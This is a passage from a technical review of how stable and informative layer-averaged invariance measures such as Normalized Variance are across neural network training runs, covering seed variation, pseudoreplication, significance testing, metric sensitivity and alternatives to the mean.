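Goodfellow and colleagues used a top-fraction mean in an older invariance measure because they hypothesised that different groups of units are invariant to different transformations. Quiroga and colleagues accept that this may be true for some datasets and models. They object that Goodfellow and colleagues gave no support for the hypothesis and no method for choosing the fraction, and that the best fraction may differ between transformations. The objection is fair, though choosing the fraction to drop for a trimmed mean also takes judgement.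 In both cases, researchers should choose the fraction before looking at the results.

The median can also be less stable than the mean. If the units' values are independent and follow a bell curve, the median of a wide layer has a standard deviation between instances about 1.25 times that of the mean, so it needs about 57% more units to be equally stable. When there are many extreme values, the median can be more stable than the mean. Variation that shifts all units equally moves both by the same amount.

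A median is also a poor baseline if it changes for unrelated reasons. McClendon and colleagues track massive activations by dividing the largest value by the median, and warn that this ratio can rise while the largest value is falling, because the median falls faster during training. For NV, it makes sense to compute both the mean and the median. If one rises while the other falls from one instance to the next, the individual values will show whether a few extreme ratios are responsible.

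## How stable layer means are across training runs

How much a layer mean varies between seeds depends on how strongly the layer's units vary together, which has to be measured experimentally for ordinary deep networks. Quiroga and colleagues ran such an experiment for Normalized Variance (NV), using thirty instances of a small convolutional network in each condition.

### Thirty networks per condition

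The network, SimpleConv, has only convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers. It was the simplest design they found that reached about 80% accuracy on CIFAR10, and the version for MNIST has half as many channels and units per layer. They used three sets of 25 transformations, and one transformation in each set leaves the image unchanged. The first set rotates the image by different angles. The second stretches or shrinks its height, its width or both, by eight factors between 0.5 and 1.25. The third shifts it by 5%, 10% or 15% in eight directions.

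Quiroga and colleagues used two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR10, and three sets of transformations, which gave six conditions. In each condition, they trained thirty instances of the same architecture from different random weights, on images transformed by the same set. They trained every instance until it converged, and accuracy was always above 95% on MNIST and above 75% on CIFAR10. They then measured NV on the test images, using the same set of transformations as in training.

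They plotted each instance's layer means as a line from the first layer to the last. The thirty lines within a condition nearly coincide, and the standard deviation is very low in most layers. Changing the dataset or the kind of transformation visibly changes the line. The seed therefore mattered much less than the data and the transformations. Quiroga had reported the same result in the 2020 thesis summary, using ten instances trained on rotated MNIST digits.

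Quiroga and colleagues plot the standard deviations as bars but do not give their numerical values, so the result is hard to use for judging a small difference between two new networks. Thirty instances are enough to estimate such a standard deviation fairly well. If layer means are normally distributed across seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is 0.80 to 1.34 times the estimate. With ten instances it is 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate, and with five it is 0.60 to 2.87 times, so a network's layer means can vary more than twice as much as five instances suggest.

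### Before and during training

Layer means are also stable in untrained networks. Quiroga and colleagues measured thirty sets of random starting weights, and again the layer means hardly differed. Random weights in reasonably wide layers already produce similar averages, so agreement between trained instances is not, by itself, evidence that training leads them to the same solution.

Quiroga notes in the thesis summary that the averages show a trend from layer to layer in the trained networks but not in the untrained ones. If all the instances start with nearly the same flat line and end with nearly the same slope, training has changed them all in nearly the same way. This is better evidence of a reproducible effect than the closeness of the final lines.

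Quiroga and colleagues also measured networks before training, after training, and at 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 50% of the planned passes over the data. The pattern across layers was mostly in place within the first one or two passes, and it differed from the untrained pattern. After that, NV changed only slightly in the early convolutional layers. It changed more in the last convolutional layers and the fully connected layers, where it mostly fell. If training stops too early, layer means are therefore more likely to be misleading near the output than near the input. The timing is coarse for MNIST because training took so few passes that several of the planned measurements fell on the same pass.

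Their remarks about training are hard to reconcile. They describe the pattern after the first passes as different from the one at the start, but a few sentences later they call the distributions before and after training "quite similar". They then say that training on transformed images makes the instances converge. Quiroga (2021), in *Invariance and Same-Equivariance Measures for Convolutional Neural Networks*, goes further and describes the pattern as "dependent only on the network design and not on the training process".

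Taken literally, that last statement is wrong, because the layer means change during training and differ between datasets. The experiments do support the narrower claim that the pattern hardly depends on random differences between training runs, such as the starting weights. Quiroga may well have meant this.

### What the significance test shows

Besides plotting the means, Quiroga and colleagues compared the whole distribution of NV in each layer across the thirty instances. They used the k-sample Anderson-Darling test, whose null hypothesis is that all the samples come from the same population. Each sample was the set of NVs of one instance's units in one layer.

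For any threshold x, let Fᵢ(x) be the share of units in instance i whose NV is at most x, and let H(x) be the same share for all instances pooled. With nᵢ units in instance i, the test statistic is

A² = Σᵢ nᵢ ∫ (Fᵢ(x) − H(x))² / [H(x)(1 − H(x))] dH(x)

The test statistic adds up the squared gaps between each instance's distribution and the pooled distribution, giving more weight to gaps near the two ends, where the denominator is small. It can be large even when the means are equal. Suppose one instance has NVs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and another has 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Both means are 0.4, but a third of the first instance's units have an NV below 0.25 and none of the second's do. This difference could easily be chance with three units, but the test would detect it with hundreds of units in the same proportions.

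The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least this large if the null hypothesis is true, so a small p-value is evidence that the distributions differ. The documentation of SciPy's *anderson_ksamp*, a Python function for this test, has an example with two random samples from distributions whose centres are half a standard deviation apart. The p-value is 0.013, which is low enough to reject a common distribution at the 5% level but not the 1% level.

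In their online manuscript, Quiroga and colleagues reverse the usual reading of p-values, writing that a higher p-value indicates different distributions. They report that only a few p-values exceeded 0.1% and conclude that the measure hardly varies with the starting weights. On the usual reading, the same p-values mean that the instances' distributions differ in almost every layer.

A wording error does not explain this. If the units were independent draws from one common distribution, p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only about one layer in a thousand would have a p-value below 0.1%, but nearly all of them did. The mismatch would remain if the reported numbers were really 1 − p, because those would be spread evenly too.

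The 0.1% figure may also come from the software. By default, SciPy never returns a p-value below 0.1% or above 25% for this test, because it interpolates from a table that covers only that range. Quiroga and colleagues do not name their software, but they cite the 1987 paper that SciPy's function is based on. If they used SciPy, "few p-values above 0.1%" means that almost every layer gave the lowest value the function can return.

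So the test most likely found that the distributions differ. The plots are consistent with that, because a significance test shows whether a difference is detectable, not how large it is. Suppose a layer has 512 units whose NVs have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1% of their variance is shared by all the units of an instance. The layer mean then has a standard deviation of 0.011 across seeds, so almost all of the thirty lines would pass within about 0.02 of their average and look like one thick line on a plot that runs from 0 to 1. If the units shared no variance, the standard deviation would be 0.0044, and the variance of the means would be a sixth as large. With thirty instances, a sixfold difference in variance is far too large to be chance, and a test on all 15,360 units would easily reject the null hypothesis.

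The null hypothesis is that an instance's units have nothing in common beyond what all instances share. There was little reason to believe this, and a large enough sample will reject it even if the differences between instances are too small to matter. Quiroga and colleagues had the same problem elsewhere in the paper when they tried to measure invariance with analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether a unit's average activation is the same under every transformation. The test classified nearly every unit as not invariant, and they concluded that it was too sensitive to be of much use.

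A more informative summary would be the size of the shared part, which anyone with several instances can estimate. Let B be the variance of the layer means across instances, W the average variance of the units' values within one instance, and n the number of units. Private variation alone would give the layer means a variance of W/n, so

shared fraction r ≈ (B − W/n) / (B − W/n + W)

In the example, B is 0.011², or 0.000121, W is about 0.01, and W/n is about 0.00002. The estimate of r is then 0.0001/0.0101, or about 0.01, as it should be. r could be estimated the same way for each layer from the thirty instances, and the estimates would be more useful than the p-values.

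### Why the instance is the replicate

The shared part matters more when researchers compare two conditions, such as training with and without rotated images. Five instances per condition with 512 units each give 2,560 values of NV per condition, but these values are not independent observations.

Neuroscientists have long faced the same temptation. When a study has only a few mice, researchers are inclined to analyse individual neurons to make the sample as large as possible (*Analyzing Clustered Data*). But neurons from one mouse tend to resemble each other, so the total number of neurons overstates the evidence. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) defines pseudoreplication as treating observations as independent when they are not. It found that 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* had made this mistake, and that another 36% may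 have done so but gave too little detail to tell. The mistake is possible whenever a study takes several measurements from each animal or other cluster, as at least 53% of the papers in five leading neuroscience journals did, according to *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* (2015).

*Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* (2026) defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment, and the observational unit as the smallest entity that yields a measurement. The sample size is the number of experimental units. A researcher can train one network instance on rotated images and another on upright ones, but cannot assign rotated images to unit 17 and upright images to unit 18 of the same network. The instance is therefore the experimental unit, and the individual units within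 it are only observational units.

To see how much this changes the result, let s be the standard deviation of one unit's value over seeds, and suppose again that 1% of its variance is shared. If all 2,560 values per condition were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two conditions would be

s√(2/2,560) = 0.028s

The correct calculation starts from the variance of one layer mean, which is s²(0.01 + 0.99/512), or 0.0119s². With five instances per condition, the standard error is

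s√(2 × 0.0119/5) = 0.069s

Counting units makes the comparison look about two and a half times as precise as it is. If the conditions do not really differ, a test at the 5% level will then give a significant result 43% of the time. Wider layers make this worse, as the next table shows for five instances per condition.

| Units in the layer | Standard error, counting units | Correct standard error | False positives at the 5% level |
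|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.079s | 0.101s | 12% |
| 512 | 0.028s | 0.069s | 43% |
| 4,096 | 0.010s | 0.064s | 76% |

Going from 512 to 4,096 units hardly lowers the correct standard error, while training twenty instances per condition instead of five would halve it.

The remedy is to compute one layer mean per instance and compare those. Suppose five instances trained on upright images have layer means of 0.41, 0.44, 0.39, 0.42 and 0.44, and five trained on rotated images have 0.38, 0.36, 0.41, 0.37 and 0.38. The averages are 0.42 and 0.38, and the sample variances are 0.00045 and 0.00035. The standard error of the difference is √((0.00045 + 0.00035)/5), or about 0.0126, so the difference of 0.04 is 3.2 standard errors. This is significant at the 5% level, where the threshold for ten instances in all is 2.3. Someone who had trained only the third instance in each group would have found 0.39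 and 0.41 and drawn the opposite conclusion, that rotated images make the layer less invariant.

Reducing thousands of values to ten by averaging need not waste information. McNabb and Murayama (2021), in *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience*, point out that when all clusters have the same size, averaging is mathematically equivalent to multilevel modelling, a more elaborate method that keeps every value and estimates the variation within and between clusters together. Instances with the same architecture meet this condition because they have the same number of units, unlike mice, which rarely yield equal numbers of neurons. If a researcher drops some units, such as dead ones, the equivalence no longer holds exactly, but the cluster sizes will usually still be close.

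### When one instance is enough

Quiroga's practical argument for stable layer means was that they save researchers from training several instances. Neuroscientists have made a similar argument about monkeys, which are scarce and expensive. *Would you agree if N is three?* (2025) argues that if a study can't include enough animals to support conclusions about the population, it can draw conclusions only about the animals in it, and one animal is enough to do that. By the same reasoning, one trained network is enough to establish facts about that network.

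A researcher can generalize from a single instance only by knowing in advance how much the layer mean varies across seeds. Let σ be the standard deviation of that mean. The difference between two instances from the same condition then has a standard deviation of √2·σ, so a gap between two single instances is convincing only if it exceeds two of these standard deviations, or about 2.8σ. In the 2019 comparison by Quiroga and colleagues, rotated training images lowered the average NV of the simple network on CIFAR10 by 0.31. That gap is convincing if σ is below 0.11, which is very plausible judging from the thirty-instance plots. The gap of 0.04 for ResNet on MNIST would require a σ below 0.014, but the thirty-instance experiment did not include ResNet, so it can't be used to check this.

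A value of σ estimated for one architecture, dataset and measure may not apply to another. A sensible compromise is to train several instances in one condition, estimate σ from them, and rely on single instances only for differences many times larger than σ.

### Error from the choice of images

The images and transformations used to compute NV also introduce error, separate from the seed. When Quiroga and colleagues compared tables of different sizes, this error was at most 10.6% with 24 images and 24 transformations, and at most 1.5% with 385 of each. Adding images or transformations always reduced it. They recommend 385 of each as a reasonable compromise, since that needs about 3% as many activations as their reference table. For a layer mean of 0.5, an error of 10.6% is 0.053, which is more than the gap between the two ResNets, while an error of 1.5% is less than 0.008.

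Using more images can't replace training more instances, because it only makes the value for each instance more precise. Measuring every instance on the same images gives them some error in common, which cancels when we compare them. Selecting new random images for each instance would add that error to the apparent variation between seeds, so a perfectly stable layer mean could look unstable.

The choice of angles adds error only if the 25 angles are meant to represent rotation in general, because a question about exactly those 25 is fully covered by measuring them all. The images nearly always represent a larger population, but which images are used seems to matter little on these datasets, since Quiroga and colleagues got the same results from the training images as from the test images.

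### Fifty language models

The fifty runs that van der Wal and colleagues assembled in *PolyPythias* allow a similar comparison for language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, though of different quantities. The seed determines both the starting weights and the training batches. The software shuffles whole documents before joining them into sequences of equal length, so models with different seeds see different sequences, not just a different order. Changing the seed is therefore a tougher test of stability than changing the starting weights alone.

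Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds of a given model size, but the individual answers were not. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7, out of a maximum of 1, around step 1,000 of 143,000. By step 10,000 it had fallen to its final level of about 0.5, although the models had become more accurate. An average over many questions can therefore be stable while the individual answers vary, much as a layer mean can be stable while no unit has a counterpart in another network.

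Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as a word's part of speech or the topic of a text, from the models' activations. They fitted the classifiers separately to each model, so coordinate 17 need not mean the same thing in two models. The amount of information the classifiers could extract, another measure that doesn't depend on matching units, followed a similar course in all seeds, and for most tasks it had levelled off by about step 10,000.

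Measures of gender bias, by contrast, varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues think this variation comes more from unreliable tests, some of which have too few questions, than from real differences in bias. If they are right, computing NV from too few images causes the same problem, because measurement error then looks like variation between instances.

For anyone planning to train a single network, the most important result concerns the two outliers among the 410-million-parameter models. Van der Wal and colleagues standardized the final accuracies within each model size, using four tasks on which every model did better than chance, and looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the mean. Only these two runs were that far out, and only they had spikes in their training error.

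A model picked at random from the ten largest would have a one-in-five chance of being an outlier. Three models picked at random would include at least one outlier 53% of the time, but comparing it with the other models would usually reveal it. Even if none of the thirty convolutional networks is an outlier, the true rate of outliers could be as high as one run in ten, because thirty good runs in a row would not be very surprising at that rate.

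The rule of two standard deviations can miss outliers when there are few runs, because the outliers themselves inflate the standard deviation. If eight of ten runs had the same accuracy and two were equally bad, each bad run would be only 1.9 standard deviations from the mean, however bad it was. With so few runs, plotting every layer mean, as Quiroga and colleagues did, is safer than relying on the rule. Checking the training error for spikes also helps.

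Larger collections of this kind are rare because of their cost. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one set of ten models with 7 billion parameters, trained from different seeds, but its intermediate versions are not public. They have released about 7,000 saved versions of their own models, which anyone could use to measure how layer means vary over ten seeds and five sizes. Both outliers were at the largest size, but two cases are too few to tell whether bad runs become more common as models grow.

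## What a stable layer mean can fail to show

The fourth premise in the argument for layer means is that the mean still carries the information a researcher wants. Stability does not guarantee this. A measure that gave every unit the value 1 would have the same layer means in every instance but would be useless. We compare two conditions by measuring the gap between their layer means relative to the standard deviation across seeds, so a small standard deviation helps only if there is a gap. A measure must therefore also be sensitive, meaning it reliably changes when the property of interest changes.

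### A measure that is almost always 1

The analysis of variance (ANOVA) measure that Quiroga and colleagues found too sensitive comes close to this useless case. It uses the same table as Normalized Variance (NV) and tests whether the columns have different means. The test statistic is

F = n × V / SV

where n is the number of images, V is the variance of the column means and SV is the Sample Variance. If F is larger than chance could plausibly make it, the unit counts as not invariant and gets a 1. Otherwise it gets a 0. The layer mean is then the share of units that the test labels as not invariant.

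The problem is that F grows with the number of images, n, even when the variances stay the same. In the table with rows (1, 3) and (5, 7), the column means are 3 and 5, so V is 2, SV is 8 and F is 2 × 2/8 = 0.5, which is much too small to reject invariance. With 10,000 images and the same variances, F would be 2,500. NV would be 0.25 in both cases.

Quiroga and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, but this makes it only slightly harder for a unit to get a 1. Even at a level of one in a million, with 25 transformations and 10,000 images, an F of about 3 is enough for a 1, and V is then only 0.03% of SV. If rotation shifts the activation by the same amount for every image, Transformation Variance (TV) equals V, so a unit with an NV of 0.0003 still gets a 1. Nearly every unit in the network that Quiroga and colleagues tested got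 a 1. The layer means of this measure would therefore be close to 1 in any instance and would hardly vary between seeds.

The test can also count a unit as invariant when it responds strongly to rotation, because the changes can cancel across images. Suppose a unit's rows are (1, 3) and (3, 1). Rotation changes the activation for both images, and NV is 1, but both column means are 2, so F is 0 and the unit counts as invariant. Equal column means therefore don't guarantee invariance, although Quiroga and colleagues treat the two as equivalent.

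### Training for more invariance

A network's true invariance is unknown, so testing whether a measure is sensitive to it requires a substitute for the true value. Quiroga and colleagues used how much the training images were transformed. They trained networks on progressively harder sets of one kind of transformation, starting with unaltered images, and measured every network against the hardest set. If they had measured each network against its own training set, both the network and the test would have changed, and they couldn't have separated the two effects.

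A network trained only on upright images is very inaccurate on rotated ones, and training on rotated images restores most of the accuracy. Invariance should therefore increase along the series, at least in the final layer. NV changed as expected, mostly in the fully connected layers, with smaller and less regular changes in the last convolutional layers. Quiroga and colleagues plot these changes but do not compare their size with the spread across seeds, though their thirty-network experiment suggests that the spread is small.

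We can most safely expect invariance at the output, because a network that recognizes a 7 at every angle must have output units that respond similarly at every angle. Its early units could still detect strokes at different angles, which later layers then combine. So when NV hardly changes in the early layers, we can't tell whether invariance there stayed the same or NV failed to capture a change. The test supports NV as a measure of invariance near the output of one simple network, but is much less informative about earlier layers.

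### The firing-rate measure

Quiroga and colleagues put an older measure through the same test. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, proposed several tests of how well learned features ignore irrelevant changes in the input. Their invariance measure borrows the idea of firing from neuroscience. A unit fires when its activation, or the negative of its activation for some units, exceeds a threshold. Ohn (2016) gives the formulas in a presentation with the same title as the paper:

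- the global firing rate G is the share of all inputs on which the unit fires;
- the local firing rate L is the share of transformed copies of the unit's strongest inputs on which it fires;
- the invariance score is L/G.

Suppose the threshold makes a unit fire on 100 of 10,000 images, so G is 0.01. We take the images that activate it most strongly and rotate each by many angles. If the unit fires on 60% of the rotated copies, its score is 0.6/0.01 = 60. The highest possible score is 100, and a score of 1 means that the unit fires on rotated copies no more often than on random images. High scores therefore mean more invariance, whereas for NV low values do. *Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) applied the measure to images at ten sizes and explains that L alone is not enough because a unit that fires on almost anything also fires on transformed images.

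In the sensitivity test, this measure did not track the increase in training transformations, and in many cases it gave lower invariance to networks trained on transformed images. The result appears to count strongly against the measure, but Quiroga and colleagues were promoting a competing measure and tested a slightly different version of the original method.

Quiroga and colleagues changed the threshold because finding the exact top 1% of a unit's activations requires storing all of them, which is impractical for large networks. They instead calculated where the threshold would be if the activations followed a bell curve, but many units' activations don't follow one. If a unit's activations follow an exponential distribution, for example, they exceed this threshold on 3.6% of inputs instead of 1%, and the unit's highest possible score falls from 100 to 28. Quiroga and colleagues say that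 the interpretation stays the same because only the value of the threshold changes.

One of their own results suggests otherwise. Their version of the measure scored convolutional layers as less invariant than the activation functions directly after them. These were ELUs, which always return a larger output for a larger input, so they preserve the ranking of a unit's activations. The top 1% of inputs are therefore the same before and after the ELU, and with the exact threshold the score would be the same too. The difference they saw as a flaw in the measure most likely came from their approximation.

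The formula in their paper also differs from the original, because it averages the local firing rate over all images instead of only the unit's strongest ones. Suppose a unit fires on 1% of upright images and on a completely different 1% once the images are rotated. With this formula, L and G are both 0.01, so the unit scores 1, the same as a perfectly invariant unit. They print the threshold condition in a form that would make units fire on 99% of inputs, but this is probably a misprint because they give the intended rate as 1% elsewhere. If their code follows the printed formula, the test shows little about the measure that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. A fair comparison would use the original definition and the exact threshold, which is feasible for a network as small as SimpleConv.

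### Stable values that do not track function

A measure can also vary a lot, agree across seeds, and still fail to reflect what a layer contributes to the network. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) examines one such measure, which researchers compute from a layer's weights without running any data through the network. It is the exponent of a power law fitted to the distribution of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is the layer's weight matrix. These eigenvalues describe how strongly W stretches its inputs in different directions. The exponent is supposed to indicate how well the layer has trained. Values between 2 and 6 count as good, lower values as a sign of overfitting and higher ones as a sign of too little training.

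They trained 100 networks on the MNIST digits, each with five hidden layers of 512 units. They then reset one layer of a trained network at a time to the random weights it had before training, and measured the loss of accuracy. The standard deviations in the table are converted from the paper's standard errors.

| Weight layer | Mean exponent after training | Standard deviation over 100 networks | Accuracy lost after reset (percentage points) |
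|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.82 | 0.25 | 39.9 |
| 2 | 4.21 | 0.39 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 4.13 | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 4.14 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4.19 | 0.34 | 1.7 |
| 6 (output) | 3.79 | 8.05 | 7.0 |

In the first five layers, the exponent varies between networks by less than a tenth of its mean, which looks impressive if stability is the only test. It varies more in the output layer, probably because that layer's matrix has only ten non-zero eigenvalues, too few to fit a power law reliably.

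Resetting layer 3, 4 or 5 lowers accuracy by less than two points from about 97%, and the network still gives the same answer on more than 96% of the test images. But the reset layer's exponent varies widely and is mostly far above 6. When Mason-Williams and colleagues instead gave a layer new random weights, accuracy fell roughly to chance, while the exponents looked much the same as after a reset. The correlation between exponent and accuracy was about −0.05. So the exponent changed even when the network's function hardly did, and it did not show whether a change had ruined the network's accuracy.

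A high exponent is arguably correct for a reset layer, because that layer is untrained even if the network doesn't need it to be trained. But an exponent in the good range doesn't show that a layer has been trained. Mason-Williams and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of weights for a layer of this size, and about 17% of them had exponents in the good range without any training.

Larger networks gave similar results. GPT2-Large predicts the next token correctly 43.9% of the time on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Randomizing the weights in the matrix that prepares the inputs of one attention layer lowered its accuracy only to 43.6% on average, but raised that matrix's exponent to about 23, compared with an average of 4 over the original model's layers.

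Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute the stability of the exponents across ordinary training runs partly to the starting weights. Networks that began with higher exponents also tended to finish with higher ones, and the usual way of drawing starting weights leads to final values between 2 and 6. They also trained three groups of networks with every layer's exponent kept within a set range (2 to 6, 10 to 12, or 18 to 20), and all three groups reached around 90% accuracy. Separately trained networks can therefore have similar values of a measure because they share a training recipe, even if they could perform equally well with very different values.

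This is a reason for caution about layer means but not a direct test of them, because the exponent is a single value for a whole matrix, not an average over units. NV also has the advantage of using activations. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured how often units in the altered layer were active on different inputs than in the original, and this disagreement had a rank correlation of −0.78 with accuracy. But their measure compares a layer with its own earlier state, while NV describes a single layer, so NV may not do as well. The reset experiment would be easy to repeat with NV. If resetting a layer barely affected how the network handled rotated images but greatly changed the layer's mean NV, the mean would be a poor guide to the network's invariance.

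### What the average hides

Even a sensitive measure loses information when we average it. Suppose every unit in one layer has an NV of 0.5, while in another layer half the units have an NV of 0 and half have an NV of 1. Both layer means are 0.5, but the rest of the network receives very different inputs from the two layers.

The next layer computes weighted sums of the units. If the units are uncorrelated, a sum with weights w₁, w₂, … has

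NV = (w₁²TV₁ + w₂²TV₂ + …) / (w₁²SV₁ + w₂²SV₂ + …)

In the uniform layer, every TV is half the corresponding SV, so the sum has an NV of 0.5 whatever the weights are. In the split layer, the next layer can give the responsive units weights of zero, which makes the sum perfectly invariant. It could also weight only the responsive units, so that the sum retains as much information about the angle as possible, which would be useful for a network that has to estimate how far an object has turned. Correlations between units complicate this, because two units with opposite responses to rotation can cancel each other out, and the mean doesn't show that either.

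Changes in individual units can also cancel out. If training on rotated images lowers the NV of half the units by 0.2 and raises that of the other half by 0.2, the layer mean does not change. Someone who compared only the means would conclude that training on rotated images has no effect on the layer.

Each unit's value also involves an average. TV is the mean of the row variances, so a unit whose two rows have variances of 0 and 4 has the same TV as a unit whose rows both have a variance of 2. The first unit might be fully invariant for pictures of cars and respond strongly to rotation in pictures of birds. Quiroga and colleagues note that some units respond only to certain classes, so their activations form several clusters instead of one. They suggest replacing the variance with the average distance between all pairs of activations, which requires no assumption about clusters. But if the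 distances are squared, this average is twice the variance, so the ratio stays the same. Computing the measure separately for each class would show the difference between cars and birds more directly.

A layer can score well partly because of something other than the main content of the images. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) examines an invariance score for the layers of VGG-16, an image classifier. The score is the average similarity between pairs of inputs that should count as versions of the same thing, here frames of a video, divided by the average similarity between all pairs. It increased steadily with depth and peaked at layer 31. The researchers traced the peak score back to the images and found that part of it came from unexpected objects, including a corner flag and a small red object. They compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic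 but was reacting to its questioner.

### Steady means of unreliable scores

Averaging can also hide how unreliable the individual values are. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied this for the features, or directions, that sparse autoencoders find in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. One language model writes a description of a feature from passages that activate it, such as "algebraic equations", and another scores the description. The *detection* score measures how well the second model distinguishes ten passages that activate the feature from ten that don't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect result gives 1. The *simulation* score is the correlation between the second model's predictions of how strongly the feature responds to each piece of text and the real activations.

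The study repeats measurements on the same trained models, so it is about measurement error, such as the change in NV when someone computes it from a different sample of images. It does not compare training runs with different seeds.

For each feature, van der Ben and colleagues made five random draws of ten passages from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly. They wrote and scored a new description for each draw. The averages over features were:

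| Draw | Detection, Pythia-160M | Simulation, Pythia-160M | Simulation, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.611 | 0.206 | 0.151 |
| 2 | 0.617 | 0.273 | 0.205 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.522 | 0.459 |
| 4 | 0.618 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| 5 | 0.616 | −0.124 | −0.128 |

The mean detection score hardly moves. To see whether the individual scores are equally steady, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation,

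ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

where the variance within features is how much a single feature's score changes from draw to draw. An ICC of 1 means that each feature keeps its score. For detection on Pythia-160M it was 0.178, so more than four fifths of the variance came from the draw and not from lasting differences between features. On average, only about one of the ten best-scoring features in one draw was also among the ten best in another. A researcher who chose features to study from a single draw would mostly be choosing at random.

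A low ICC can mean that the scores are noisy or that the features are alike, and here both seem to be true. With ten passages of each kind, a single changed answer moves the detection score by 0.05, about as much as the standard deviation between features. The test is too coarse to rank features that differ by less than one answer, but it can still produce a reliable average over a couple of hundred features because the errors largely cancel.

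For simulation scores, even the means are unstable under repeated draws. Van der Ben and colleagues write that mean scores are stable across most conditions, which is true of detection but not of simulation. If each feature's simulation score varied independently, the average over about 200 features would move by only about 0.02 from draw to draw, but it ranged from −0.124 to 0.522. Something must have raised or lowered the scores of many features together, which is the same effect as the shared part of the variation between seeds.

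In the last two columns, the five draws come in the same order for both language models, and the values are close. Two random orderings of five draws would agree less than 1% of the time. So the differences probably come from something tied to the draw itself, such as how the procedure selected the passages for scoring, rather than from which passages each feature happened to get. Van der Ben and colleagues also suspect the scoring passages, because the descriptions hardly changed. For one feature, all five draws led to nearly identical descriptions about algebra, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

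For NV, the equivalent risk is to compute a stable layer mean and then single out the ten most invariant units as if their individual values were equally stable. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check that would also work here. It involves repeating the measurement on several random samples, computing the ICC, and counting how many of the top-ranked items recur. They see reason for caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top group recurs less than twice as often as expected by chance. Values that pass the check are repeatable but may still not measure the right thing.

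### Alternatives to the mean

Some of the information lost in the mean is easy to recover, because many other summaries also ignore the order of the units. Quantiles are the simplest of these. The 10% quantile of a layer is the value below which a tenth of the units fall, and the median is the 50% quantile. The table compares the uniform and split layers with a skewed layer, in which 80% of the units have an NV of 0.25 and the rest 1.5.

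| Layer | Mean | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Split | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Skewed | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

The outer quantiles distinguish all three layers. The median doesn't separate the first two, and it is very unstable in a split layer. If 257 of 512 units have an NV of 0, the median is 0. If two of those units change to an NV of 1 in the next instance, the median becomes 1, while the mean moves by only 0.004. A quantile is unreliable wherever few units have values near it, so it's better to use several quantiles than one.

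The top-fraction mean is useful for checking whether a layer contains some highly invariant units. If it covers the top 20% of units, as in *Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks*, the split layer would score as perfectly invariant.

Comparing whole distributions keeps more information than comparing means. A distance between distributions is more useful here than the significance test that Quiroga and colleagues used, because it measures how large a difference is. For two layers with the same number of units, we can sort the values in each layer from smallest to largest, pair them in order, and average the absolute differences. Between the uniform and split layers, every pair differs by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5 although the means are equal. This method does not assume that paired units do the same thing. To judge whether two conditions differ, a researcher can compare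 the distances between instances of different conditions with those between instances of the same condition.

Some comparisons of distributions compare only their means. Van der Ben and colleagues could not match features across different designs of sparse autoencoder, so they compared the score distributions using Cohen's d. This is the difference between two means divided by the typical standard deviation within the groups, so it is zero for the uniform and split layers, which have the same mean. On Pythia-160M, the largest value in magnitude was −0.44, on the simulation score, but the same two designs differed by only 0.01 on another score. The paper rightly says that small values of d do not rule out differences between individual features.

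Even a complete distribution of NVs doesn't identify which units are invariant. Two layers could have exactly the same NVs even if the invariant units respond to the object's shape in one layer and to the background in the other. Quiroga and colleagues suggest that future work study groups of units, a level of detail between single units and whole layers. To compare instances with different seeds, a group must be defined by behaviour, such as "units that respond more to sevens than to any other digit". Researchers can then find the group in each instance and compare its mean NV without pairing individual units.

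Smaller groups have less stable means. If 1% of the variance is shared, the mean over a group of 20 units has a standard deviation more than twice that of the mean over 512 units. The group's size can also differ between instances, and a few units near the boundary may move in or out. Groups of matched units pose a further problem because they make up a smaller share of larger networks.

The definition of a group should not depend on the measure under study. If a researcher selects the units with the lowest NV, the group will have a low mean NV by construction. It is safer to define the group by another property, using one set of images, and compute NV on a different set. For digits, one could group units by the digit that activates them most strongly in upright training images, then measure NV on rotated test images. If the units most activated by sevens had a low NV in every network instance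 and those most activated by sixes had a high one, this would be a reproducible finding that a layer mean could not reveal.

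## Whether the same layer does the same job in every network

Comparing the mean of layer 5 in two instances makes sense only if the two layers play similar roles in their networks. Quiroga and colleagues assumed this, but other researchers have tested it. The usual test checks whether layer 5 of one instance is more similar to layer 5 of another instance than to any of that other instance's remaining layers. Individual units in one instance may have no counterparts in the other, so the test needs a similarity measure that compares whole layers on the same inputs.

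### Finding a layer's counterpart

One widely used measure is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it, we run both networks on the same inputs and put each layer's activations in a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. We then subtract each column's mean. If X and Y are the resulting tables,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

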